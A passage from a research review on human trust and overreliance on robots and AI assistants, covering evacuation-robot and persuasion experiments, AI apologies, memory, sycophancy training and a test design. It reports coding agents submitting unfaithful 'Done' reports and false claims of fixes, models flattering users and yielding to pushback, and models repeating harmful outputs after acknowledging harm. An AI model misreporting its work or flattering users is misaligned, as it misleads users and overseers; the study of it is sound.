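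## Do people who trust a machine more follow its wrong advice more?

The dispute over visible adaptation matters in practice only if higher trust ratings lead to overreliance. Ratings predict overreliance poorly, because people sometimes obey machines they say they distrust. *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) compared a home companion robot that worked correctly with one that made mistakes. The robot also asked participants to do several unusual things, such as pour orange juice over a plant. The mistakes lowered people's ratings of the robot's reliability and trustworthiness but had little effect on whether they did what it asked. The kind of request mattered more, including whether the participant could undo the action.

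Some people comply even when they suspect danger. *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* (Wagner) describes an experiment by Booth and colleagues (2017) in which a robot tried to get students to let it through a secure door. The students had recently received security warnings and did not know they were in an experiment. When the robot had an excuse for coming in, 80% opened the door. In interviews afterwards, 15 students said they had considered that it might have a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway.

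Trust and reliance can also rise together. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a four-week safari holiday. Each day they chose between going on safari and taking a dull drive to a village where they could check whether the robot had fed the cat. As the robot kept working, their trust rose and they checked less often. In the fourth week the robot failed on three consecutive days, and the cat died if the participant had gone on safari on those days.

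Checking less often was a reasonable response to the robot's record. After 21 successful days, this robot's reliability is 22 ÷ 23, or 96%, by the formula used earlier for the warehouse robot. But a 4% chance of failure each day is still high for an animal with no other source of food. If the participants made a mistake, it may have been giving too little weight to the harm a failure would do.

### A robot guide in a staged fire

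*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot they had just seen fail. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led 26 people, one at a time, to a conference room, 13 of them efficiently and 13 by a roundabout route. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and its mistakes included entering the wrong room and circling twice (Georgia Tech Research Institute, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?*, 2016).

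While each participant was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. All 26 participants followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in, which was marked with exit signs.

The researchers had expected the robot's mistakes to put people off, as mistakes had in earlier computer simulations. But 13 people are too few to show that the mistakes had no effect. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot after seeing it fail, all 13 would follow it about one time in 18.

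The robot led people towards a real exit, so following it was not clearly overreliance either. Robinette and colleagues tested wrong advice in only one of three small follow-up conditions, in which the robot directed six people to a dark room blocked by furniture. In another, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told five people that it had broken down. In the third, also with five people, the robot was immobilised.

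In WUSF's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette says that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, two stood beside it and three went to the front door. The first 26 all followed, so the other 11 followers and all five who didn't follow were in the follow-up conditions. The experiment's most direct evidence of overreliance comes from only six people, whom the robot sent to the dark room. Most of them did not leave the way they had come in.

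People may also have followed the robot for other reasons. Researchers at Georgia Tech suggest that it became an authority figure under the time pressure of the emergency, but the authority may have been the experimenter's. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers had told participants they were also testing the robot's ability to guide people to a room. Robinette and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have followed the robot out of politeness, or because they thought they had to in order to complete the experiment.

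Participants may also have overlooked the marked exit. Wagner, who worked on the experiment, reports that they concentrated on the robot and few noticed the exit sign. They still knew the door they had come in through, and evacuees usually leave that way, so the robot did change where people went. But it may have done so by holding their attention, and a large arrow might have worked as well.

Some participants probably doubted that the fire was real, since they gave the emergency low scores for realism, and following a bad guide does little harm if there is no fire. Ullrich and colleagues instead suggest that a sense of danger may make people trust a robot more, partly because they can share responsibility for the outcome with it. The low realism scores make this explanation less likely here, although participants did say that they trusted the robot.

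*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger experiment, in which researchers set off a smoke alarm during what 112 people believed was an ordinary robot study. A robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and 95% followed. This experiment took place in a laboratory, however. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) argues that researchers can't assume laboratory results will predict what people do in a real emergency, when they are tense and may react to a robot without considering how well it performs.

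None of these robots apologised, promised to improve or claimed to have learned. The experiments therefore show how readily people follow a robot that does not adapt, but not whether they would follow it more if it did. Where all 26 people followed a robot that said nothing about its mistakes, an apology could not have raised the number.

### Reasons given to evacuees

A robot's messages can change behaviour more when few people follow it to begin with. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues created this situation in a computer simulation for *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020). A robot led people to a meeting room, taking a needless figure-of-eight route around office cubicles. An emergency then began, and a crowd of animated characters ran left while the robot pointed right. The robot showed a different message to each of four groups of about 60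 people. The researchers compared these groups with people from an earlier experiment whose robot had shown no message.

| The robot's message | People who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| "Excuse me, would you like to follow me?" | 22% |
| The same, with "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, with "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, with "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

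The last two messages led significantly more people to follow the robot than no message did. The empty reason, "because I am a robot", had no clear effect. The most persuasive message gave a reason that would have been good if true, but it was false because the two exits were equally far away. Participants had no way to check the claim before choosing, and they had just watched the robot get lost in the same building.

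This is evidence that a machine's words can change what people do even when its performance stays the same. But the messages were not a response to the person or to the robot's earlier error, so they don't count as visible adaptation. The earlier simulations, in which an apology worked better during the emergency than right after the mistake, come closer.

In the simulation, people's answers also differed from their actions. Across the four messages, 47% of participants said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance, but only about 31% were recorded in the corridor leading to its exit. The survey made people look more compliant than they were, whereas the ratings in Salem and colleagues' experiment made them look more cautious. A researcher with only a questionnaire therefore can't tell whether it overstates or understates compliance.

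### Assistants that were always right or always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) recorded who accepted wrong advice from chatbots. Across four experiments, a total of 934 people received advice. Each person first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-ten size (the answer is day nine, but day five is tempting).

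Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was a language model in the first three experiments, and either a language model or another participant in the fourth. Jones and colleagues told the adviser which answer to defend and allowed it to make false claims. Over the first four questions, the adviser was either always right, right half the time, or always wrong. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's initial answer.

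Some participants were told the correct answer after each discussion, and others were not. The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
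| 3: AI, participant confident and correct | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI, participant confident and correct | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4: AI, participant confident | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4: Human, participant confident | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

The third experiment measures overreliance most clearly. The fifth question was the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, averaging 95%, and the assistant always defended the wrong answer, so everyone who switched gave up a correct answer because of bad advice. Among participants who could see whether the answers were right, 67% switched if the assistant had been right four times and 21% if it had been wrong four times. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that chance could easily produce, so the assistant's record had no detectable effect.

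The 67% is an overreliance rate, but these participants had good reason to trust the helpful assistant. Whenever it had disagreed with them before, the feedback had shown that it was right and they were wrong. Feedback brought people's reliance into line with the assistant's record, but this also left them more likely to follow its first wrong advice after a good run. The same could happen to users of a machine that has visibly improved.

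In the first experiment, participants were very unsure of their answers to the fifth question, with an average confidence of 21%, so Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The 21-point difference between that estimate and the 61% who switched with the always-wrong assistant is a fairer measure of its influence. Its advice on the fifth question was also right for about half of the participants.

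People's ratings of the assistants also didn't match their behaviour in these experiments. In the first, people rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong assistant's advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, although most had just followed it. In the second, people without feedback rated the always-right assistant as wrong less often than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both about equally.

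People could sometimes resist a false argument without trusting the assistant less. In the third experiment, the assistant persuaded 81% of the people it disagreed with when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, among those who received no feedback on the first four questions. Yet people who had been given only wrong advice were no harder to persuade on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

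This ability to resist falsehoods depended on confidence. Across the experiments, the assistants' arguments for right and wrong answers worked about equally well on people who were 50% confident in their own answer. Among people who were 90% confident, arguments for right answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. But 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as experts in a subject were no better at resisting persuasion, while people who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat better.

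The experiments probably exaggerate how persuasive an ordinary assistant is. Jones and colleagues instructed their assistant to persuade, and participants earned nothing for being right. Participants also received either perfect feedback or none, while people outside the laboratory often get partial or delayed evidence about advice they followed. Five short conversations in one session can't show how people treat an assistant they have used for months.

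### Conversation, bare hints and human advisers

In the third experiment, some participants saw only a message naming one answer as correct, instead of having a conversation. This hint persuaded 17% of people on the fifth question, while a conversation persuaded 42%. The always-right and always-wrong records had similar effects on hints and conversations. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that people mostly learned whether the adviser's answers were worth following, and that the conversations themselves added little trust.

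The 25-point difference shows that the same wrong answer can become much more persuasive when an assistant explains and defends it. It doesn't measure the effect of friendliness alone, because a conversation includes arguments as well as manner.

The fourth experiment compared AI with human advisers. Across all five questions, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. The AI already had an advantage on the first question, before it had any track record. When the adviser disagreed with them on that question, 83% of people switched to the AI's answer and 50% to the human's.

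Participants may have preferred the AI because it argued better. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and when it was defending the right answer, it made false statements in 5% of conversations. Human advisers did so in 35%, making up claims such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, but 94% of those talking to the AI recognised that it was one.

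An adviser's record mattered more when the adviser was an AI. On the fifth question, 90% of people followed an AI that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers the difference was only six points, which chance could explain. This fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that seeing errors put people off an algorithm more than off a human. But people followed the AI so often to begin with that, even after it had made two errors in four questions, they followed it about as often as they followed a human who had made none.

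People relied heavily on the AI from the start. Their reliance did not clearly rise when the AI kept being right, and it fell when feedback exposed the AI's errors. On this evidence, an assistant doesn't need a warm manner or a display of learning for people to rely on it at first. Adaptation would matter more later, if it kept reliance high after people had seen errors that should have lowered it.

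### Flattery and changes of mind

Jones and colleagues also used a language model to label 3,563 conversations for 14 features, including flattery, mathematical arguments and appeals to authority. They then looked at which features were associated with successful persuasion in conversations where an AI adviser disagreed with the participant.

Flattery was most consistently linked with successful persuasion. The odds that the assistant would persuade a participant were about 2.5 times as high when it flattered them in its opening message. If it would otherwise have persuaded 50% of participants, that would mean about 71% with flattery. This estimate adjusts for the length of the participant's first message and whether it expressed disagreement.

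The link is only a correlation. Nobody assigned the flattery at random, so the assistant may have flattered people who already seemed open to its argument. Another friendly behaviour, acknowledging the participant's view (as in "that's a common thought"), was associated with failure when examined alone, and had no clear link with success or failure once the researchers accounted for the other features. The flattery result fits the view that a responsive manner inflates trust, but showing that flattery caused people to switch would require an experiment like Yazan and colleagues', with the same answer in different tones.

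The assistants sometimes visibly adapted to the participant by conceding. They conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they had a right one, so a concession was excellent evidence that the assistant had been wrong. When an assistant conceded after a disagreement, only 8% of people ended up with the answer it had first defended.

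Ordinary chatbots yield to pushback much less selectively than the assistants in these experiments. Those assistants could usually have answered correctly but were instructed to argue for wrong answers, so a participant who objected was often pushing them towards the correct answer. In Naveed and Fain's tests, persistent pressure from a simulated user often left an ordinary model with a wrong answer. A user who sees such a model change its answer has much less reason to believe the new one.

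### When users cannot check the answers

None of these experiments varied whether the adviser apologised, made a promise or claimed to have learned, so applying their results to adaptation is an inference. Someone deciding whether to follow an adviser can consider its record, the advice itself and how the adviser presents it. Jones and colleagues' participants made no detectable use of the record when they received no feedback. Presentation can then have more influence, especially on users who know too little to judge the advice. Chatbot users are often in that position, because people tend to ask about things they don't already know.

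The comparison with bare hints partly supports this inference. When the assistant had always been wrong, the advantage of conversation over a hint was 32 percentage points without feedback (48% against 16%) and 15 points with it (21% against 6%). Feedback seems to have limited how much a bad adviser could persuade people. But when the assistant had always been right, the advantage was 19 points without feedback and 42 with it. Feedback may therefore make a persuasive manner less effective only when it reveals a bad record, and the groups were too small to establish even that.

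The inference is stronger for warmth, flattery and claims of learning than for apologies. A user who can't check the answers may learn of an error only because the assistant admits it. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study kept following an assistant whose false arguments they had often resisted, apparently because nothing confirmed their doubts. An admission from the assistant might have confirmed those doubts and made people more careful. So an apology could lower reliance when users wouldn't otherwise notice the error, even if it raises reliance when everyone has already seen it.

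## Do apologies and corrections from a machine predict better behaviour?

People should rely on a machine more after it apologises only to the extent that an apology is more likely when the fault has been fixed than when it hasn't.

### What a claim of repair is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts a number on this. Suppose the chance that a fault is fixed is 30%. The machine says "fixed" in 95% of the cases where it is fixed and in 90% of the cases where it isn't. Then:

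P(fixed | claim) = (0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 ÷ 0.915 = 31%

When the machine says "fixed", the probability that it has made the fix rises by one percentage point. In 1,000 such cases, the machine would tell the user "fixed" 915 times, and 630 of those claims would be false.

Now suppose the machine says "fixed" only after passing a test, which it passes in 95% of fixed cases and 10% of unfixed ones. If 30% of faults are fixed, the chance of a fix after the claim is 0.285 ÷ (0.285 + 0.07), or 80%. The user hears the same word from both machines, but the tested one rarely says it when the fault remains. If it makes no claim, the chance of a fix falls to 2%. With a weaker test that half of the unfixed cases also passed, the claim would raise the chance only to 45%.

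Most research on machine apologies has focused on how they are worded and received. In *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies from 2020 to 2023 and used research on people to list twelve components of an effective apology. These include accepting responsibility, expressing regret, resolving to improve and offering to make up for the harm. Only one component, "demonstration", requires the offender to carry out what the apology promised. Harland and colleagues found little technical work on the abilities a machine would need to do this.

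Coding agents, which write and edit software, show how uninformative a claim of success can be. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5 submitted a fix in every run but solved the problem in 44% of them, so a submission didn't help predict whether the problem was solved.

An agent's work can pass its tests and still not do what the user needs. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done", but had put the work in a different place from the one the user's request was tracking. Another agent raised a service's default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the search page still requested 100.

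Admissions of failure were more reliable in *AgentSWE* (2026), which checked agents' final reports against records of their work. All nine unsupported reports claimed that the work was complete, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. An agent trained to look successful is unlikely to invent a failure, so users can usually believe such an admission.

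### What can change after feedback

When a user corrects a deployed assistant, the correction can affect the current conversation, a stored memory, a later version of the model, or none of these.

| What changes | How long the change lasts | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Until the conversation ends | The correction and the replies that follow it |
| Stored memory | Until someone edits or deletes the note | The note, if the product shows it, but not whether the assistant will apply it |
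| A retrained model | Until the next update | At most an announcement, and not whether this user's feedback played any part |
| Nothing | – | An apology that may look the same as any other |

Within a conversation, the model receives the earlier messages along with each new one, so it can take a correction into account without learning anything permanent. Memory extends this to later conversations without changing the model itself. *PersistBench* (2026) explains that an assistant with memory saves short statements about the user, either after each message (as in ChatGPT) or at the end of a session (as in Claude). In the simplest design, it then adds all of them to the text the model receives with the next question.

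Changing the model requires retraining, which the developer does later and for everyone at once. OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). An assistant that promises a user never to repeat a mistake therefore depends on a saved note or its developer to keep that promise. If the product has no memory, the chance that the next conversation will benefit is close to zero, with or without the promise.

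### What an apology says about the answer

An apology might at least show that the assistant has reconsidered its answer. To test this, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, challenged 14 language models on questions of fact, explanation and advice, whether or not the model's answer was right. The challenges ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Another model then classified the 32,340 replies.

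The models apologised in 33% of replies. They changed their original claim in 41.3% of the replies with an apology and 31.9% of those without one. An apology is therefore only weak evidence that the claim changed at all, since the models apologised in about 39% of the replies that changed the claim and 30% of the replies that kept it.

An apology was even weaker evidence of an error. About 96% of the models' first answers to the factual questions were correct, so most apologies on those questions must have followed a right answer. The user's tone mattered more, since models apologised in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones. These apologies were far less informative than the concessions in Jones and colleagues' persuasion experiments.

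Human annotators often disagreed about whether a reply had kept a claim or softened it, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They agreed almost perfectly about which replies contained an apology.

### Giving up right answers and repairing wrong ones

A changed answer is an improvement only if the first one was wrong. Alnasser and colleagues cite early tests, reported in a 2024 paper by Laban and colleagues, in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?", and accuracy fell by 17% on average.

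Current models are much steadier on plain facts. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked eight recent models 200 questions and then pushed a particular answer three times in a row. On questions with a known answer, the pushed answer was always wrong. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the models ended up adopting it in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts. On logic puzzles, the rate was 6.4% when a single clue was enough to refute the pushed answer and 29.7% when the model had to combine at least four clues.

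On the harder puzzles, the models adopted the wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't reliably solve, compared with 3.5% about puzzles they could. When Yang and colleagues ran two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with maximum reasoning, neither adopted a wrong answer to a reasoning problem in any conversation. Without reasoning, their rates on the harder puzzles had been 19.2% and 12.5%.

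On personal choices, however, 77% of conversations across the eight models ended with the model endorsing the choice the user was pushing. GPT-5.6 Luna did so about 90% of the time, with or without reasoning. A user who has seen an assistant stand firm on facts could easily overrate its independence when asking whether to quit a job.

These tests pushed models toward wrong answers, so they can't show whether the models accept good corrections. A model that never changed its answers would have scored perfectly. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured how often small open models abandon right answers and how often they correct wrong ones. Lee asked them multiple-choice questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of the models, Qwen3-4B, initially answered 66% of general-knowledge questions correctly. When allowed a full reply to the challenge, it abandoned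 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones.

In 1,000 questions, that means about 90 right answers lost and 147 wrong ones repaired, a gain of 5.7 percentage points. When Lee cut the replies off at 96 tokens (well under a hundred words), the model repaired only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and overall accuracy fell slightly. Lee expresses the balance as a break-even rule. If *k* is the share of right answers that the model abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers that it repairs, a challenge helps only when the model's initial accuracy is below:

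c ÷ (c + k)

For Qwen3-4B this comes to 43.2 ÷ (43.2 + 13.6), or 76%. So the same tendency to reconsider that helps a model with 66% accuracy would hurt one with 85%, which has more right answers to lose. Both rates change with the subject. On easier science questions, Qwen3-4B abandoned far fewer right answers, and the challenge still helped at an initial accuracy of 86%.

Concessions were again a poor guide to behaviour. Another model in Lee's study, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80% of its full replies with a phrase such as "You're right" or "I apologize", yet it abandoned only 20% of its right answers and corrected only 34% of its wrong ones.

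*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less favourable result for short factual answers. When challenged without new information, models dropped right answers but did not correct wrong ones. The kind of question may account for the difference, because a model can find a slip by reworking a problem but can't recall a date it never learned.

### Repeating the error

Even within a conversation, an assistant can apologise and then fail in the same way. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) includes a conversation in which a student tried to debug a program. ChatGPT kept apologising for the confusion and proposing new explanations but never produced a working fix, and the student eventually dropped the subject.

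One cause is that models tend to repeat text that is already in front of them. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that could issue commands to other software. After a command failed and the error message appeared in the transcript, the models wrote exactly the same command on 19% of items, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the command in the transcript, and the error message did little to counteract it. The rate may well be lower in the large models behind commercial assistants.

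Starting a new conversation removes both the failed attempt and the correction. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) collected requests for harmful messages that ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 should have refused but fulfilled. When the researchers criticised the output in the same conversation, the systems acknowledged the harm in every case. The researchers then sent the same requests in new conversations.

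| | Original failures | Failed again the same day | Failed again a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 142 | 137 (96%) | 140 (99%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 52 (96%) | 54 (100%) |

The acknowledgements did not predict how the models behaved in the next conversation. Lyu and colleagues used a programming interface that kept no history between sessions, so a consumer app with memory might have done better. The systems could refuse, however. When the researchers put a short warning about the harm before each request, all six systems refused almost every time, including four that had otherwise refused fewer than 1% of requests. The same information had no lasting effect when it was given afterwards as criticism.

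### When the correction is stored

Memory can carry a correction into the next conversation, but the assistant still has to find it, prefer it to older notes and act on it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took corrections that real users had given to coding agents, such as an instruction to clean up temporary files before finishing, and tested whether agents followed them on later tasks. Without any record of the corrections, agents met 31.6% of the requirements that applied. With Mem0, a widely used memory system, they still met only 42.5%.

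Retrieval was only part of the problem, because agents still met only 55% of the requirements when the researchers gave the model every rule directly. Some agents repeated a rule in their plans and then didn't follow it. An agent that writes "I'll remember that" can therefore remember the correction and still not change its behaviour.

Old information can also outlast its correction. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, planted an outdated answer in four memory systems and later added a verified correction. When the systems had stored the old answer once, it never reappeared, and 98% of final answers were correct. When they had retrieved it six times and saved a new copy each time, it reappeared in 20–23% of answers after the correction, and 64–68% of final answers were correct. The copies all came from one source but crowded out the correction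 as if they were independent evidence. Thirty further searches did not weaken them. The researchers created this conflict deliberately, so their figures don't show how often it arises in ordinary use.

A similar problem appears in Hermes, a personal agent that keeps notes between chats. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found that after a user revised a value, Hermes's memory still held the outdated one in 27–47% of cases.

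Memory also preserves the user's mistakes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested personal agents with simulated users who made one-sided claims and then asked related questions in a new chat. The agents relied on the claim in their later answers in 68.1% of runs where they had saved it and 35.6% where they had not. Agents may have been more likely to save claims they already accepted, which would exaggerate the difference. But in 38.8% of runs the agent also recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning a passing opinion into a settled fact. Editing the note reduced the problem more than correcting the agent in conversation did, although only by about six percentage points. An agent that visibly remembers its user may therefore be less accurate as a result.

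### Training a model to please

Retraining can change a model permanently, but whether the model improves depends on what the training rewards. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026; preprint July 2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models on real conversations after rewriting the assistant's replies to sound warmer while keeping the content the same.

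The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on tests of general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The originals were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the test. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

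Ibrahim and colleagues put three of the models through the same training with replies rewritten to be curt and neutral, and those models did about as well as the originals or better, so training in general did not cause the damage. The warm models had not simply become less capable either, since nearly all kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, also raised errors, but by less and not as consistently.

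Yazan and colleagues' warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one, but a model trained to be warm gives worse answers, especially when the user is sad or mistaken. A user who takes the model's sympathy as a sign of competence will therefore expect its answers to be better when they are worse.

A related problem appeared in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

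In its later account, OpenAI says it trains models by scoring their responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added scores based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. It notes that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, which fits the experiments in which people rated agreeing assistants more highly.

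So ChatGPT really had learned from its users, but the updated version deserved less trust. The usual checks didn't reveal the problem. The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had to discover for themselves that the assistant they had learned to judge had changed.

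### Assistants that do learn

Machines may still be able to learn from correction. Zhou and colleagues built a system, also called TellOnce, that turns a user's correction into a rule, works out when the rule applies and, where possible, writes a check for it. Before using a check, the system tests it on examples that follow the rule and examples that break it. On later tasks, it uses the check to catch violations and has the agent revise its work before the user sees it.

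The researchers let simulated users correct agents on one set of tasks, then froze what the agents had learned and gave them new tasks without further corrections. On the ClawArena benchmark, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna violated 99.8% of the users' applicable preferences without memory, 83.1% with Mem0 and 34.7% with TellOnce. The gain varied with the model, and an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 still violated 68.8% with TellOnce.

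A user who saw this improvement would have good reason to expect the agent to keep following their rules. They would have less reason to expect better work in general, because the agent's score on the tasks themselves hardly changed (77.4 without memory and 77.2 with TellOnce). On a separate set of coding tasks, however, feedback from earlier tasks improved the quality of later work.

Agents can also learn from errors they find themselves. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), agents worked out and saved a lesson from each failure, then retried 185 tasks they had failed. They solved 18.9% of them on all three later attempts, compared with 9.7% for agents without the lessons. The lessons nearly doubled the success rate, but the agents still failed at least once more on about four in five of the tasks.

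## How to test a product for trust that its adaptation has not earned

Some assistants improve after feedback and others only appear to, so evidence about adaptive machines in general can't show whether people trust a particular product too much. A company or outside evaluator can test this with an experiment that varies how much the product actually improves separately from how much it appears to improve.

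### The four arms

Suppose the product answers yes-or-no questions about household bills. The current version is right 70% of the time, and a new version 85%. The team tests each version with and without a message in which the assistant claims to have learned from the user. This gives four groups, or arms, and the team assigns each participant to one at random. To test an apology or a warmer tone instead, the team would replace the message.

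Participants first answer all the questions alone, as in Jones and colleagues' persuasion experiments. For each person, the team can then pick a question that the person got right and have the assistant answer it wrongly. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend planting such errors because fluent answers make it hard to tell quality from correctness.

Everyone then answers a first set of questions with the current version and sees it make some mistakes. After that, the message appears in two of the arms, and two of the arms switch to the new version. The second set starts with one planted error and ends with another. The first planted error comes before anyone has seen the new version at work, so its better performance can't yet have changed anyone's trust. This error can also show a brief effect of the message that fades once people see more results. The last planted error shows whether the message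 still has an effect after people have seen those results.

Unearned trust is the effect of the message on overreliance when nothing has changed:

unearned trust = share following wrong advice with an empty display − share following it with no change

The table shows invented results for the end of the second set.

| Arm | Wrong answers per 100 | Share of wrong answers followed | Wrong answers followed per 100 |
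|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30 | 40% | 12 |
| Empty display | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Silent change | 15 | 45% | 7 |
| Announced change | 15 | 55% | 8 |

Unearned trust is 10 percentage points here, and it leads users to accept three more wrong answers in every 100. People in the announced-change arm follow the largest share of wrong answers, but they accept fewer in total than people using the old version. Anyone who sensibly relies more on a better assistant will also follow a larger share of its remaining errors. A company that compared only the old product with the new, announced one could mistake that increase for unearned trust.

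Honeycutt and colleagues came closest to this design. In their 2020 experiment, they tied the claim of learning to making corrections, and in their 2026 photograph experiment, they kept accuracy constant. Neither experiment measured whether people followed wrong advice.

The empty display deceives participants. The team should therefore use invented bills and explain the deception afterwards.

### A neutral message of equal length

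If the other arms showed no message, any difference could come from the extra text or time. Heron and Lau acknowledge a similar problem with their responsive robot.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024). Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

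The arms without a claim of learning should therefore show a neutral message of the same length. One pair, at 17 words each, would be:

- **Claim:** "I have learned from the corrections you gave me, and my next answers will be more accurate."
- **Neutral:** "You have finished the first set of questions, and the next set will have the same format."

Any pause should also be the same for every group. In the 2020 experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, only the people who heard the claim had to wait between rounds.

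*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control for explanations of energy forecasts. Adding text raised confidence, whatever the text contained. The control is worth copying, though the result may not carry over to human users because the judges were language models standing in for people.

An apology needs a different control because it also alerts the user to an error. The team could compare "That answer was wrong, and I have now fixed the cause" with "That answer was wrong, and the next question is now ready", which has the same admission but no claim of a repair.

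### Feedback, later sessions and other tasks

Half the participants in each arm should be told the correct answer after every question, which makes eight groups. This would show whether a claim of learning has more influence on people who aren't told the answers, as Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest. The company should give most weight to the condition that is closer to normal use.

Three sessions over several weeks, with planted errors in each, would show whether the trust gained from a promise survives the next failure. The no-change arm would show how much of any rise in trust came from familiarity alone. For advice whose results take time to appear, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest following up days or weeks later.

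Every arm of the test should have the same kinds of error. In the puzzle experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, ratings of the robot fell less when it repeated one type of failure than when it failed in different ways. A new version that made more varied errors than the old one could lose trust for that reason alone.

Trust can also spread to tasks where nothing has improved. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one AI system for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. When people's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, they started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. People might therefore trust an assistant more on pensions after it claims to have learned about electricity bills. A few pension questions at the end of the test would show whether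 they do. Carry-over is also a reason to put each person in only one arm.

### How many people the test needs

A test with too few people will usually miss a real effect. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For a rise from 40% to 50% in wrong advice followed, with one planted error per person, the calculation is:

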